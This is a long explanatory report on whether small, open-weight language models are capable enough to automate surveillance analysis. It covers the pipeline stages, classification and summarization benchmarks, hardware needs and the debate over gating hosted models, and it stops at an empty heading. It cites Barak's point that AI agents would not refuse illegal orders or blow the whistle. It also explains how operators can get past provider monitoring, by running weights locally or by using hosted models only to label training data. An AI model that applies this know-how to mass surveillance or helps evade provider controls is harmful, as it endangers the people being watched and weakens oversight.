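# Whether small and open-weight AI models are enough for automated surveillance

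## What surveillance analysis involves and what the claim says

Surveillance analysis turns collected data about people into labels, records, summaries and lists of targets. It follows collection, which includes tapping lines, filming streets, and buying or seizing files. Until recently, analysis mostly meant people reading and listening. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of the reading, but it is still unclear how capable they need to be. If the work requires the most capable models, the few companies that host them have a say in who uses them for surveillance, but they have much less say if a modest model on a police force's own computer is enough.

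### More data than readers

For a long time an agency could collect more than its staff could read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, dealt with this by hiring more people. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Stasi Records Archive*, by 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, roughly one person in sixty, and its archive holds 111 kilometres of documents. A staff that large was a political weakness as well as an expense. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but blogs for himself, points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) that authoritarian regimes needed a big, obedient bureaucracy, and that the KGB purged its own ranks to keep it loyal. He argues that AI agents would not leak, blow the whistle or refuse an illegal order.

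At the US National Security Agency (NSA), machines collected data faster than people could analyze it. The Intercept's *Drowning in Information* (2016), which draws on the agency's internal newsletter, reports that by early 2004 the NSA held more than 85 billion records of phone and online calls and was adding 125 million a day, while only half of its roughly 2,300 "language missions" had qualified staff. The Intercept's *NSA officials privately criticize “collect it all” surveillance* (2015), an article on documents leaked by the whistleblower Edward Snowden, reports that in 2011 a deputy director in the agency's signals intelligence branch put the data in the system at 2 petabytes, or 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets, and asked how many cabinets that made per analyst. GCHQ, the British counterpart, warned in a slideshow that an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may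 have time to follow it up, but that three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use".

The shortage of readers has continued past the Snowden years. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, receives about 4 million suspicious activity reports a year and reads almost none of them. US immigration agents search that database about a million times a year. An unread report can still do harm, because anyone who already has a name can look it up. But there are too few readers to go through all the reports and find out which names to look up.

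Agencies tried to use automation to reduce the demand on analysts' attention well before language models existed. One NSA columnist, quoted by The Intercept, doubted it would work, because extra computing power had often increased that demand. The objection still applies, since producing leads faster does not increase the number of officers available to act on them. But the older tools mostly helped analysts search, while a language model can also do some of the reading.

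### One message, six stages

Suppose an interior ministry wants to know who is organizing protests against a rise in train fares. Its officers work in English. Its intercept system picks up a nine-second voice message in Spanish, which means: "Tell Marta we're meeting Thursday at six, the usual place behind the station. She should bring the banners. And Luis shouldn't come." (The ministry and the message are invented.)

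1. Transcription and translation. The audio file goes in, along with both phone numbers and the time of sending. Spanish text comes out, then English text.
2. Classification. The text goes in with a written question, such as whether the speaker is organizing a protest. A label comes out, here "yes", often with a score, and the operator decides how high a score must be before a message counts as flagged. Most messages go no further.
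3. Entity extraction. The flagged text goes in and a set of fields comes out: two people, Marta and Luis; a time, Thursday at 18:00; a place, "behind the station"; an object, banners. Even this takes some interpretation, since "six" could be the morning and the station has no name.
4. Linking to a record. The fields and phone numbers go in, together with whatever databases the ministry holds. Pointers to actual people come out. The sender's number leads to a subscriber. The sender's call history contains two Martas, and the system picks the one the sender rings every week. Luis stays unidentified.
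5. Summary. The linked record and earlier messages involving the same people go in. A few sentences come out: the sender is arranging a protest near the station on Thursday, Marta will bring banners, and the sender wants Luis kept away.
6. Human decision. An officer receives the summary, probably in a ranked list with many others, and drops the matter, orders more watching, sends a patrol to the station or has Marta detained.

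Errors in one stage carry into later stages. If the first stage turns "Marta" into "Marco", the fourth may attach the message to a stranger, and the summary will read just as fluently. If the second stage misses the message, no officer will know about it. The fifth stage can also add errors. Luis may have the flu, or his friends may think he is an informer, but the message doesn't include a reason, so a summary that includes one contains made-up evidence.

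Some of this work, such as linking people by phone number, is ordinary database work and needs no language model. The Intercept reported that the NSA was already mapping who knows whom from call records alone in 2004, a practice it called "information chaining", and that the agency's newsletter credited such techniques with helping to capture two senior al Qaeda operatives. Language models could now also automate the steps that depend on what free text means.

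Three measures describe how well a system flags messages. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages concern the protests, and a system flags 60 messages, 40 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of relevant messages that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are relevant, is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of irrelevant messages that it wrongly flags, is 20 out of 950, or about 2 percent.

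Whether those numbers are sufficient depends on the operator. A prosecutor who must convince a court needs high precision, but a regime that mainly wants people to feel watched can tolerate many mistakes, because mistaken arrests also frighten people. In August 2026, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) newsletter described two Moscow police officers beating a 15-year-old after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. That system compared faces, not text, but the case illustrates how little accuracy an operator may require before acting. "Sufficient" therefore means good enough given the errors the operator tolerates, at a price the operator will pay.

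### Whether analysis counts as surveillance

People often call all this "mass surveillance", but the phrase has no settled meaning. Its meaning became a practical question in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column in the legal publication Lawfare, sided with the company but found the limit it had set unclear. Wittes argues that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law and that it covers both legal and illegal practices. It would be legal, for example, to film everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's door and match their faces against pictures of known terrorists, but illegal to target Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants.

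Wittes would limit the term to covert bulk acquisition of data on Americans for intelligence purposes, without a warrant or other legal process. This definition is broader than the usual one because it covers data such as satellite images and medical records as well as communications. It is also narrower because it excludes processing or analyzing data the government already holds. Wittes leaves out analysis because a ban on it would cover too much, including studies of vaccination patterns or a map of where Americans live near a place the military is thinking of bombing.

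OpenAI set a different limit in its own agreement with the Pentagon. As Barak describes it in the Windows on Theory essay, the agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available information about people in the US. On that reading, analyzing data that a government bought legally and that nobody intercepted can count as mass surveillance.

A definition of surveillance that ends at acquisition leaves out all six stages above. If surveillance was limited by a shortage of people to read the data, rather than a shortage of data, those are the stages AI changes most. Wittes is still right that a ban on analyzing large datasets about people would be unworkable. The narrower term "surveillance analysis" can be used whether or not the definition of surveillance ends at acquisition. It covers both lawful and unlawful work, whether open or secret, and calling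 something surveillance analysis does not settle whether it is wrong.

### Small, open, local, hosted

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, and the computer combines them with the input to calculate each piece of output. To run the model at a reasonable speed, the computer must hold the parameters in fast memory, so how many there are largely determines what hardware is sufficient. The memory they take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight.

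| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits. This rounding can reduce quality somewhat, although developers can train a model to compensate. A model needs a little more memory than the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter. For the 12-billion-parameter version of its Gemma 4 model, Google lists 26.7 GB at 16 bits and 6.7 GB at 4 bits, including a 20 percent allowance for overhead. Google aimed that version at consumer laptops with at least 16 GB of memory, according to *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026).

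Models need more memory to process longer inputs. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* reports that a 12-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, stored at 4 bits, needs 7.2 GB for its weights, plus 0.8 GB to handle about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 25.6 GB to handle 128,000. A laptop can therefore easily label one text message, but it may not have enough memory to summarize a person's last two years of messages in a single pass.

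A small model here means one that has fewer than about 30 billion parameters and can run on a single consumer or workstation machine. A recent example is Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on November 20, 2026. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reported that it has 26 billion parameters and runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory. It is also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them, and train them further on their own examples.

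Open-weight models can be large. Inkling 2 Small, a sibling of Inkling 2 Mini, has 594 billion parameters despite its name and needs data-centre hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became downloadable in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. The chipmaker AMD ran the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, on eight data-centre processors. A ministry can buy a server with eight such processors, but a town police department probably will not.

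Where a model runs matters separately from its size. A local, or on-premises, model runs on the operator's own hardware, where its developer cannot see how it is used. HRF recommends local models to dissidents because their prompts and files need never reach a remote server, but secret police who use local models get the same protection. A hosted model runs only on its provider's machines, and the provider can log what users ask, refuse requests and close accounts. Gating means limiting who may use a hosted model and for what, whether by usage policy, refusal, monitoring, bans or restricted release. Barak's account of the OpenAI agreement includes gating through contract terms, technical safeguards around the model, and the company's own engineers on site. The gating debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given date, because the companies that make them usually keep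 them hosted.

### The claim in three parts

The argument that small and open models are enough for automated surveillance consists of three logically independent claims.

1. Small models already do the tasks well enough, at a price and an error rate that real operators would accept.
2. Restrictions on hosted models cannot reach a model that runs on the operator's own hardware.
3. Gating the most capable models is therefore irrelevant to surveillance risk, and assessors should judge the whole ecosystem (all available models, data, hardware and deployments together) instead of one new model at a time.

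Claim 1 can be tested by measurement, but people who state it confidently tend not to cite any measurements. Barak writes that automating a state's bureaucracy would not take a "Nobel laureate" level of intelligence. Ball (2026) argues in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that existing large language models could gather intelligence on protesters and advise police on whom to grab. Both may well be right, but neither was writing about models that fit on a laptop. The six stages also need not be equally easy for such a model, which could be excellent at labelling messages but poor at telling one Marta from another.

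Claim 2 is nearly true by definition once a model's weights are public. It also applies to large models, since a ministry with a server room can run Kimi K3.1 Pro as privately as a student can run Inkling 2 Mini. A model's size affects how many operators can afford to run it privately, but claim 2 does not establish how many choose to. An agency that uses a hosted model because it is better or more convenient remains subject to its provider's controls.

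Claim 3 does not follow from the other two. A model that works "well enough" may still work less well than a frontier model, so an operator who falls back on it after a ban may need more staff to catch its mistakes, or lose months rebuilding the system. A provider that monitors use may also discover an operation that would otherwise have stayed secret. Someone can also accept one half of the claim without the other, by wanting the whole ecosystem assessed and still wanting frontier models gated. Barak favours tracking AI-enabled mass surveillance the way companies track cyber and bioweapons risks, and also thinks safeguards on hosted models are worth building. On this view, the safeguards need not be perfect, because surveillance has to happen on a mass scale to be mass surveillance. That argument is reasonable for a government that has signed a contract with OpenAI, but it does not apply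 to one that has downloaded an open-weight model.

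## Benchmark tests of classification and entity extraction

Classification and entity extraction are the easiest of the six stages to test. People label some texts by hand, a model labels the same texts, and the score measures how well the two sets of labels agree. Political scientists often run such tests because they too have more tweets, speeches and news reports than anyone can read. Several studies from 2026 compare models that fit on a laptop with hosted ones, which makes them the best available evidence on whether small models do these two tasks well enough.

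### How the tests are scored

The 1,000 messages from the earlier example can be set out in a table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the protests | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| About something else | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision was 0.67 and recall 0.80. F1 combines the two by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall. A system that flagged every message would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05, so its F1 would be only about 0.10. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is misleading when the target is rare. Accuracy here is 97 percent, but a system that flagged nothing would still reach 95 percent.

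Many studies report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. The "something else" label has an F1 of 0.98, so macro-F1 in this example is 0.86. The same system scores 0.73, 0.86 or 97 percent depending on the measure, so comparing studies requires checking which measure each one used. A "point" below means 0.01.

Extraction is scored with the same formulas, counting entities instead of messages. Under the usual strict rule, an entity is correct only if its type and boundaries exactly match the human answer. The ministry's message contains five entities: Marta, Luis, "Thursday at six", "behind the station" and the banners. Suppose a system returns Marta, Luis, "Thursday" and "the station". Two of its four answers are right, and it found two of the five entities, so its F1 is 0.44. An officer could still work out most of the plan from this output, so extraction scores can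 understate how useful it is. The scores also don't measure whether the system picked the right Marta, which is determined in the linking stage.

### Three ways to get a classifier

Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, sorts the options into buying, borrowing and building.

Buying means prompting a general model. The operator writes the question and the possible labels, and the model assigns a label to each text. Researchers call this "zero-shot" when the prompt includes no labelled examples. Setup takes minutes, and adding a category only requires a new prompt. Meher was referring to hosted models, but the method is the same for an open-weight model on a laptop.

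To borrow a model, the operator takes one that someone else has trained on general text and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of the task. The model is usually an encoder, which scores a text against each label and does not generate text. Encoders typically have 100 to 450 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot. Meher fine-tuned one in about four hours on a single data-centre processor, and it then labelled 37,709 reports of terrorist attacks in five and a half minutes on a MacBook.

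Building means training a model to specialise in a subject or a type of task. ConfliBERT, for example, is an encoder whose developers trained it from scratch on news, policy documents and academic articles about armed conflict. Decision models, which appeared in September 2026, specialise in choosing among given answers. The operator supplies a question and the permitted answers, and the model scores how likely each answer is without writing any text. The first commercial decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, is a hosted service. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports that open imitations with 0.15 to 9 billion parameters followed within days.

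### Prompted models catch up

In 2024 the evidence favoured fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared five fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on news, tweets and political speeches. When the task was to classify tweets as supporting or opposing Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, the best encoder got 94 percent right. GPT-4 got 58 percent and Claude 3 Opus 61 percent, not much better than a coin toss. Beyond 200 to 500 labelled examples, adding more improved the encoders little. *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) found the same pattern across 16 datasets with somewhat older models.

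Some of the prompted scores seem implausibly low. GPT-4 was right 20 percent of the time when detecting anger in German political texts, while always answering "no anger" would have been right 71 percent of the time. A fault in the prompt or in the processing of the answers seems more likely than an inability to recognize anger, so the 2024 gap was probably smaller than it looked.

It has since disappeared on the Kavanaugh tweets. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) drew 500 tweets from the same collection, and OpenAI's gpt-5.5 labelled 95 percent of them correctly without being given any examples. The collection has been public for years, though, so Hilbig cannot rule out that the models saw test data in training.

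Hilbig mainly wanted to know whether researchers could do without hosted models. He ran five open-weight models of 14 to 31 billion parameters on one MacBook with 32 GB of memory and compared them with four hosted models on 34 political tasks, most with 500 texts each. The best local model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, had a mean F1 of 0.648, compared with 0.668 for the best hosted model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Hilbig picked the best model of each kind for each task, the hosted model led by an average of 0.015, and a local model matched or beat the hosted ones on 9 of the 34 tasks.

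Some of those wins by local models were on material similar to what an analyst would handle. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was the best of the nine at picking out news articles relevant to conflict or politics, and Gemma 4 26B was the best at finding toxic tweets in Spanish about protests. The best model did not always perform well, though. The same Qwen model also came first at sorting news stories about US protests by type, with an F1 of only 0.50.

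Ibrahim and Zaki found a larger gap. They tested 19 language models, including some of the most capable available in September 2026, on 18 social-science tasks. The table shows macro-F1, multiplied by 100, on six of those tasks. Gemma 4 31B is slightly over the size limit for a small model, but Hilbig's laptop could run it. The scores for the fine-tuned model come from a 2023 study by Ziems and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters.

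| Task | Gemma 4 31B, prompted | Best of 19 prompted models | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 80.4 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Political leaning of a short passage | 64.6 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Stance | 64.2 | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Type of figurative language | 88.2 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Type of implicit hate | 47.9 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Political leaning of a whole document | 64.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

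The choice of model hardly matters for the tasks in the first two rows. In the other rows, the best hosted model is clearly ahead of Gemma, by 18 points for whole documents. The middle column somewhat overstates the advantage of hosted models, because it uses the best one for each task, picked after seeing the results. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models in the test, scored 65.5 on stance, about the same as Gemma, so paying for a frontier model does not guarantee the best score on a given task.

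*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) also reports similar performance for Gemma 4 31B and a hosted decision model. Their scores on one benchmark differed by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

Models much smaller than this are less dependable when they are only prompted. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) tested how well models sort social-media posts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.706, while the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B averaged 0.571. Strands Decider 2B, a decision model built on the same base as Qwen3.5-2B, reached 0.669, so most of Qwen3.5-2B's shortfall came from its training rather than its size.

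Hate-speech tests show this even more clearly. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested models on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Qwen3.5-2B called almost every comment hateful and scored 0.220. Decider, a decision model that also has 2 billion parameters, scored 0.801 on the same comments, 12 points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. On three other datasets GPT-6 Sol beat Decider, by 10 points on one and by more than 20 on the other two. An operator has to test a small model on the material it will classify, because its rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another.

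### What labelled examples still buy

Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, still beats every prompted model in Ibrahim and Zaki's test on 9 of the 17 tasks that have a fine-tuned score.

Meher's test on the Global Terrorism Database shows how large the advantage can be when labels are plentiful. The fine-tuned models were trained on 170,623 attacks from before 2017, then classified later attacks using nine types. An attack can have several types, and a prediction counts as accurate only if all nine yes-or-no answers are right. These are some of the results on a sample of 2,000 attacks.

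| Model | Use | Parameters | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Specialist, fine-tuned | 110 million | 79.7% | 0.71 |
| Confli-mBERT | General encoder, fine-tuned | 177 million | 75.8% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hosted, prompted | Undisclosed | 65.9% | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Local, prompted | 14 billion | 51.9% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 | Local, prompted | 8 billion | 31.3% | 0.21 |

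The local models in this test date from 2024, and Meher did not try the most expensive hosted ones, so the gap between fine-tuning and prompting is probably narrower now. But the fine-tuned encoders are likely to keep their advantage on "Unknown", the database's category for attacks that fit nowhere else. They scored 0.61 and 0.65 on it, and no hosted model scored above 0.09. A model can learn what the database's coders meant by "Unknown" only from their decisions. Similarly, a model would presumably have to learn what a police force means by "suspicious" from the force's old files, where most of the evidence of that meaning is.

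Few operators have 170,000 examples, but they may need far fewer. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labels a trained model needs before it overtakes Jev. DeBERTa, an encoder, needed 100 to 250 on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of requests to a digital assistant. On another set of requests, it never clearly got ahead. They also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 500 labels, which two officers could produce in a day or two, the adapted model beat the original on all five datasets. With at most 2,500, it also beat Jev on all five, though only marginally on one.

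Fine-tuned models learn from one collection of labelled texts and often do badly on others. Piccolo and colleagues found that their two encoders scored 16 and 10 points lower on average when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Paschalides and colleagues trained an encoder on the YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments, where it scored at least 0.80, but it scored only 0.273 on sentences written to test hate-speech detectors. A classifier trained on last year's protests about fares might likewise miss this year's protests about conscription. A prompted model isn't fitted to one labelled dataset in this way, so it is the better choice in the first weeks of a new topic.

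### Where large models keep an edge

Rare labels are hard for both small and large models. Meher's two encoders had F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.95 on bombings, but on hijackings, which were 0.4 percent of the events, ConfliBERT scored 0.70 and the general encoder 0.37. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training examples from the database, scored slightly higher than the general encoder on macro-F1, which gives rare and common types equal weight. A large prompted model can use its existing knowledge of hijackings when the operator has few examples. Performance on rare labels matters for surveillance because the people an operator is looking for are usually a tiny minority, which also lowers precision. Performance on these labels is also hard to measure. In two of the datasets that Piccolo and colleagues used, the test texts included only one and two examples of fear, so a single answer could change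 the score substantially.

Irony is less of an obstacle than people often assume, at least in clear-cut sentences. In the closest test in Ibrahim and Zaki's set, models identify which type of figurative language a sentence uses, with sarcasm among the options. Gemma 4 31B scored within about four points of the best hosted model. This task is easier than noticing sarcasm in a stream of ordinary messages.

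Coded speech is harder to classify. In the implicit-hate task, models must identify the type of contempt in texts that convey it indirectly. Claude Opus 5 scored only about 60, 12 points ahead of Gemma. Using a hosted model does not guarantee a good score, since the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 32.5. The people who wrote these texts were also not necessarily trying to fool a machine. Protesters who agree to call the police "the weather" can change the word every week, and no benchmark of fixed texts measures how quickly a model would recognize the new meaning.

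The evidence on languages other than English is patchy. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models, open and closed, matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder at judging sentiment. The encoder beat most of them at identifying topics and genres, where the labels depend on detailed guidelines. Very small models may perform much worse outside English. In the tests by Piccolo and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.480 on German Reddit posts and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.854, even though German is one of the best-documented languages in the world. Strands Decider 2B scored 0.757 on the same posts, so this gap, too, is partly due to training. None of these classification tests includes a language such as Uyghur or Tigrinya, for which a shortage of training text would probably hurt small models most.

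Models also do worse with long written policies. On Hilbig's simplest tasks, the best hosted and best local models scored almost the same, at 0.740 and 0.735. The scores fell to 0.605 and 0.555 on the most complex tasks, which had many labels or several answers per text and usually a long codebook. Putting ten texts into one prompt to save time made some complex tasks unworkable. Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72 percent of a set of Mexican information requests. In a separate trial, gpt-5.5 did so for 68 percent of a set of protest reports, so the problem was not limited to small models.

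A longer instruction may not help. Paschalides and colleagues gave six decision-model setups and a moderation model a written definition of hate speech to match each dataset, and compared the results with those from a question alone. Adding the definition changed up to 28 percent of a model's answers. It significantly improved results in 8 of 28 comparisons and worsened them in 8. Even CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to apply written policies, agreed less with the human labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition. A ministry that gave its model a ten-page definition of extremism could change which people are flagged without improving the results.

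An operator can also keep the answers a small model is confident about and send the rest of the work to a large one. Paschalides and colleagues tried this in an exploratory test with Laya, a small local decision model, and GPT-6 Sol, and scores rose on all three datasets. The drawback for a secret operation is that the hardest messages pass through a provider's servers. The method also depends on the small model having low confidence when it is wrong. On one of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, judging empathy in support conversations, Jev was at least 90 percent confident on 78 percent of the items, but only 38 percent of those answers were right.

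### Names, places and times

For entity extraction, the evidence for small models is older. In 2023, researchers built UniversalNER by fine-tuning general models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on passages that ChatGPT had labelled. Later that year, *GLiNER* (2023) introduced a 90-million-parameter model that matched the larger UniversalNER model, both with an average F1 of 55 out of 100. The largest GLiNER model scored 5 points higher, and even the smallest, with 50 million parameters, beat ChatGPT.

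GLiNER can be so small because it picks its answers out of the text instead of writing them. The operator supplies a text and a list of wanted types in plain words, such as "person" or "meeting place". An encoder processes both together and converts each type and each short stretch of text into a list of numbers. The system then keeps the stretches whose numbers closely match those of a type. The operator can add a new type to the list without retraining the model.

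*GLiNER2* (2025) extends the approach with a single model that extracts entities, classifies text and fills in structured records. The model has fewer than 500 million parameters, runs efficiently on an ordinary processor and is free to download. It can handle two of the ministry's stages on an office computer. *GLiNER-BioMed* (2025) adapted the method to medical text, where it beat prompted models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

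However, its best F1 was about 60. If precision and recall were about equal, about four in ten of the entities it returned were wrong, and it missed about four in ten of the real ones. Names of people and towns are probably easier to extract than names of proteins and drugs, and strict scoring counts near misses as failures. Still, a system that scores 60 is far from accurate enough to fill in records without anyone checking them.

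GLiNER-BioMed also outscored the larger models that had labelled its training data. An operator can therefore use a large model only to label training data, then rely on the small one. If the large model is hosted, its provider might notice the labelling job but can't see what the small model does later. If the operator instead runs an open-weight model itself to do the labelling, no provider sees either stage.

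None of these scores measures performance on transliterated names. The same Arabic name can appear in Latin letters as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, and in a text message as "mhmd". A model may recognize each spelling as a name and still list one person as four. Whether larger models make fewer such mistakes is an open question, and for an agency that works across alphabets, the answer may matter more than a few points of F1.

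### The same technique in civic work

Ordinary organizations already do this sort of work on their own machines. mySociety is a British charity that runs WriteToThem, a site for contacting politicians. Its *Running open LLM models* describes how a staff member used OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write readable descriptions of groups of similar survey replies from WriteToThem. The replies often contain personal information, which the charity did not want to send to an outside company. A version of the model stored at 4 bits per parameter just fitted on a laptop's graphics processor.

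mySociety uses a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama to help flag correspondence about immigration on WhatDoTheyKnow. An immigration police force could use the same technique to find migrants.

The staff member found the local setup slower and more awkward to install than OpenAI's service, and had to write more detailed prompts, but got useful results. The charity's experience is evidence that a small organization can build such a tool and find it worth having, but the charity gives no accuracy figures, so it is unknown how many letters the tool gets wrong.

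### Cleaner texts and steadier labels

Benchmark texts are tidier than intercepted ones. Tweets, manifestos and news reports are already written text, and researchers have usually removed the cases that are hard to label. Piccolo and colleagues dropped 5,237 texts whose labels included more than one of their four emotions. Paschalides and colleagues left out comments on which the human labellers had no clear majority. Those are sensible choices for a test, but an intercept system has to process such messages too. It may get half a conversation in two languages, full of nicknames and possibly transcription errors, and human readers would disagree about some of the messages.

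Surveillance is also often used to predict what people are about to do, which is harder than identifying what a text says. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* includes a task about whether an online conversation will turn hostile. Every model without training labels for the task scored between 0.514 and 0.588, while guessing would score about 0.5 because the two answers were equally common. In the hate-speech tests, every decision model that Paschalides and colleagues tested scored above 0.92 at identifying which group a text was about, but none scored above 0.54 at sorting texts by the kind of abuse they contained, with threats as one of six classes. A small model could therefore be quite good at finding everyone who mentions a minority but much less reliable at identifying what each of them is doing.

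"Dissent" is an even less stable label than hate speech. The four hate-speech datasets differ on which groups count as targets, and one excludes attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual. But each has a fixed set of human answers, and most come with a written definition. A government can change what it means by dissent at any time, and may start treating jokes about train fares as subversive after a protest. The operators of real systems that classify posts choose their own labels, and outsiders cannot check the answers. If a ministry reported that its classifier had an F1 of 0.90 on dissent, the score would measure how closely the software agreed with the officers who labelled the test messages, even if those officers were wrong about the people who wrote them.

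## Benchmark tests of summarization, transcription and translation

Unlike a label, a summary can be accurate except for one detail, and that detail can get someone arrested. A summary of a phone call in a foreign language also depends on transcription and translation. Small open models exist for all three tasks. They do well on short, clean texts but much worse on ordinary phone calls, and larger models are only sometimes better.

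### How researchers judge summaries

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Its coverage, which some studies call completeness, is how much of the source's important content it includes. *DUALVIEW* (2026) measures faithfulness as the share of summary sentences without factual errors, and completeness as the share of the source's key facts that at least one summary sentence covers.

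Suppose a system summarizes the voice message about Marta like this: "The sender is arranging a meeting behind the station on Thursday at six. Marta is to bring the banners. Luis has fallen out with the group." The message supports two of the three sentences, so faithfulness is 0.67. The message has about four key facts (the time, the place, the banners and that Luis should stay away), and the summary covers three, so coverage is 0.75. The summary "Some people are planning to meet" would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for coverage.

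Other tests score whole summaries, so a ten-sentence summary with one false sentence counts as a failure. Their error rates are therefore not comparable with per-sentence rates.

Most studies use another AI model to do the checking, because people are slow at it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared such checkers with a human annotator on 492 sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29 percent. A difference of two or three points between the models being tested may therefore come from the checker.

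Researchers also ask people which summary they prefer, but people often disagree, and they can prefer a summary without knowing whether it is true. In *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026), 12 people ranked summaries of phone calls by accuracy and informativeness, and their rankings agreed only 60 percent of the time. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Pu and colleagues that people preferred machine-written summaries to freelance writers' summaries up to 84 percent of the time.

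### Short documents

On short news articles, a model small enough for a phone can write summaries as factually consistent as those of a model about 20 times its size. Xu and colleagues tested 19 models with under 4 billion parameters on 2,000 articles of 500 to 1,500 tokens, and used an automatic checker to test whether each summary was consistent with its article. They also tested larger models on the BBC articles in the set. On those articles, Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was consistent 97.6 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 95.6 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for Llama 3 70B and 98.4 percent for Qwen2 72B. The evidence on coverage is weaker, because the study measured it by similarity to summaries written by a large model.

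In Xu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.2 1B wrote inconsistent summaries for about 5 percent of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that it wrote unfaithful summaries for 64 percent of articles from the same collection. The second study was probably stricter because it checked for individual unsupported words, though the prompts and model versions may have differed too. Llama 3.1 8B did far better in the second study, at 17 percent. Both models did worst on chat conversations, at 83 percent for the 1B model and 30 percent for the 8B model.

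Size matters a great deal among the smallest models, but less consistently among larger ones. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), from a conference on language processing, lists how often various models' summaries contained hallucinations, meaning content that the source does not support.

| Model | Type | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hosted | 11.9% |
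| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hosted | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | Open, 70 billion parameters | 16.4% |
| Mistral Small | Open, 24 billion parameters | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Open, 72 billion parameters | 20.7% |

Mistral Small, the only small open model in this comparison, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had nearly three times the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is more out of date than the general pattern.

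Size is also a poor guide to performance in tests in other languages. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 1 percent of output from the Arabic model ALLaM was unfaithful, against 15.67 percent for Jais-70B, which also specialises in Arabic. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on German administrative work, including summarization, and no model came first on everything.

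### Long documents and conversations
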